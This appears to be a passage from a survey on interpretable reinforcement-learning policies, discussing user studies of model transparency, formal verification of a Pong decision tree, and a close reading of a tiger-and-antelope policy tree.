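The large mistake involved an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not, although seeing it might have been expected to help them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave almost the same results.

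Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the coefficients was essentially no longer a disadvantage. Information overload is therefore a plausible explanation. As precautions, staff who use a readable policy can decide on an action before they see the policy's choice, and the software can flag states that rarely came up during development.

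A size measure would rank the two-feature model as easier to understand. That ranking correctly predicts how well people could guess the model's output, but not whether they would rely on the model sensibly or notice its errors. The participants were laypeople and the model was a formula, so doctors reading a tree might behave differently. The study also did not involve a sequence of decisions.

### Studies of policies in sequential tasks

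There is much less evidence from people about readable policies. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to assess Pong policies from four methods, including logical rules, polynomial equations and the if-else programs from their own method, INTERPRETER. The practitioners rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER had the highest ratings on all three.

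These ratings suggest that short programs are easier to read than polynomials, at least for people who write programs. They do not show that the practitioners could predict an action or find a fault. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and recommend one with more varied participants. The ratings that five doctors gave POETREE have the same weakness.

Qian and colleagues designed a more direct test for ReShap. Participants see an Atari game state and the readable policy, and have to work out the agent's action. In a second task, they watch pairs of clips, one of the original network playing and one of the readable policy, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale.

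The first task measures simulatability, but a correct answer would be weak evidence of understanding, because ReShap's features are unnamed and people can apply the thresholds without knowing what is happening in the game. The second task measures trust, which is useful only if people trust good policies more than bad ones.

Ratings also do not always match performance. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tests summaries of policies, while the other papers in this group test trees.

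In one experiment in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with flowcharts that showed each agent separately. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, yet their ratings showed only a limited preference for the new kind. The paper suggests they may have been more used to flowcharts.

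Neither study of readable game policies tested whether people could predict the state several steps ahead. A builder could easily add such a test by showing people a starting state and the tree, asking where the agent will be after ten steps, and comparing their answers with simulated runs. To answer the third question, the builder could plant a fault, such as making a Pong program follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and count how many readers find it.

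### What a proof about a tree covers

Test runs and user studies cover only some of the states a policy may meet. Formal verification uses software to prove that a property holds for every state in a given range. Bastani and colleagues applied it to VIPER's 31-node tree, which plays a simplified Pong without an opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. They set out to prove that the paddle never misses the ball.

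Each leaf of the tree prescribes one move, and the ball travels in straight lines between bounces. The state space therefore divides into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. Standard solvers can analyze such functions.

A game could go on forever, so the proof deals with one bounce at a time. Let $Y_0$ be the set of states in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down, and let $v_t$ be its vertical speed after $t$ steps, with upward speeds positive. The claim is

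$$s_0\in Y_0\ \Rightarrow\ v_1>0\ \text{ or }\ v_2>0\ \text{ or }\dots\text{ or }\ v_{40}>0$$

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel the height of the screen twice. A falling ball can turn upwards only if the paddle hits it. It then rises, bounces off the top and enters $Y_0$ again, so the same argument applies to the next bounce.

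The solver searched for a starting state that would break the claim and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. This fault had not appeared in test runs, where the tree played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found that they could either add a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer move there or lengthen the paddle by one unit. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

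The proof applies to a game with no friction, perfect bounces and a limited range of ball speeds. It does not extend to the Atari version of Pong, because Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how that game moves from one state to the next. For the 769-node Atari tree, they could check only robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the action changes. Checking robustness requires no knowledge of the game, but it does not show that a policy plays well, because a policy that always made the same bad move would be perfectly robust.

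Bastani and colleagues' proof for cart-pole is narrower. It shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run, and it uses a linear approximation of the physics and assumes that the cart and pole start almost still and upright. The tree had a perfect score, but neither it nor its teacher was stable, meaning that they did not reliably bring the system back to rest. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree from a different teacher, and that proof covers only starting states close to the target.

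Checking the Atari tree's robustness took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network, four such checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and a fifth had not finished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that the two kinds of policy need very different verification software, so the times don't isolate the effect of the policy's form. They add that nobody has worked out how to choose properties that cover every risk. People can also prove that a policy has a property without understanding the policy.

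### Reading the tiger-and-antelope tree

In one of the problems used to test SPOT, a tiger hunts an antelope on a five-by-five grid. The tiger can move one square in any of four directions or wait. The antelope moves at random but never onto the tiger's square, so the tiger has to step onto the antelope's square to catch it. The tiger earns a reward of 1 for the catch, discounted so that an earlier catch is worth more.

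*SPOT* presents a tree of depth 3 for this problem, with eight leaves covering 625 states. It describes positions as numbers from 0 to 1, so a test such as "antelope's x is at most 0.2" picks out the left column. With columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom, the paper's description of the tree amounts to this:

```
Antelope in the left column:
   tiger in columns 1 to 3: wait or move vertically
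   tiger in columns 4 or 5: close the horizontal gap
Antelope in the top row: block its escape
Antelope anywhere else:
   tiger in rows 1 or 2: move up
   tiger in rows 3 to 5: move down
```

The paper argues that the tree is simulatable because it is shallow, and decomposable because it uses plain grid positions. This is convincing for the first of the three questions, since anyone can find the tiger's next move with three tests.

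The last two rules test only the tiger's own row, but the paper explains them as a pursuit strategy in which the tiger moves up when it is below the antelope and down when it is above it. If the tiger is in row 2 and the antelope is in row 1, the tiger moves up, away from the antelope.

Following the rules for a few steps reveals a larger problem. In this invented run, the antelope wanders for four steps before it reaches the left column:

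| Step | Antelope | Tiger | Tiger's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 3, row 1 | column 4, row 2 | up |
| 2 | column 2, row 1 | column 4, row 3 | down |
| 3 | column 2, row 2 | column 4, row 2 | up |
| 4 | column 2, row 3 | column 4, row 3 | down |
| 5 | column 1, row 3 | column 4, row 2 | left |

While the antelope is away from the left column and the top row, the tiger goes to the middle of the grid and alternates between rows 2 and 3. It never moves sideways, so it can catch the antelope there only if the antelope enters its column. Each rule is clear, but people can see the alternation only by applying the rules repeatedly.

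The purpose of the other rules is also less certain than it looks. The tree has special rules for the left column and the top row but none for the right column or the bottom row, which might suggest to a reader that the tiger is driving the antelope towards the top left corner. But the choice of the left side may only reflect where the search happened to find a good tree. The grid is symmetrical, so if the starting positions are too, a mirror image of the tree would earn the same return.

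The rules don't show how much the alternation slows the hunt. SPOT scored 0.84 on this problem with a tree of depth 3 and 0.92 with one of depth 4. These scores cover every possible path, but they don't show which rule causes the delay. To find out, a builder could run thousands of hunts and record how many steps the tiger spends under each rule. If many of those steps come from the alternation, the builder could add the difference between the two animals' rows as a feature, so that a single test could check whether the tiger is below the antelope.
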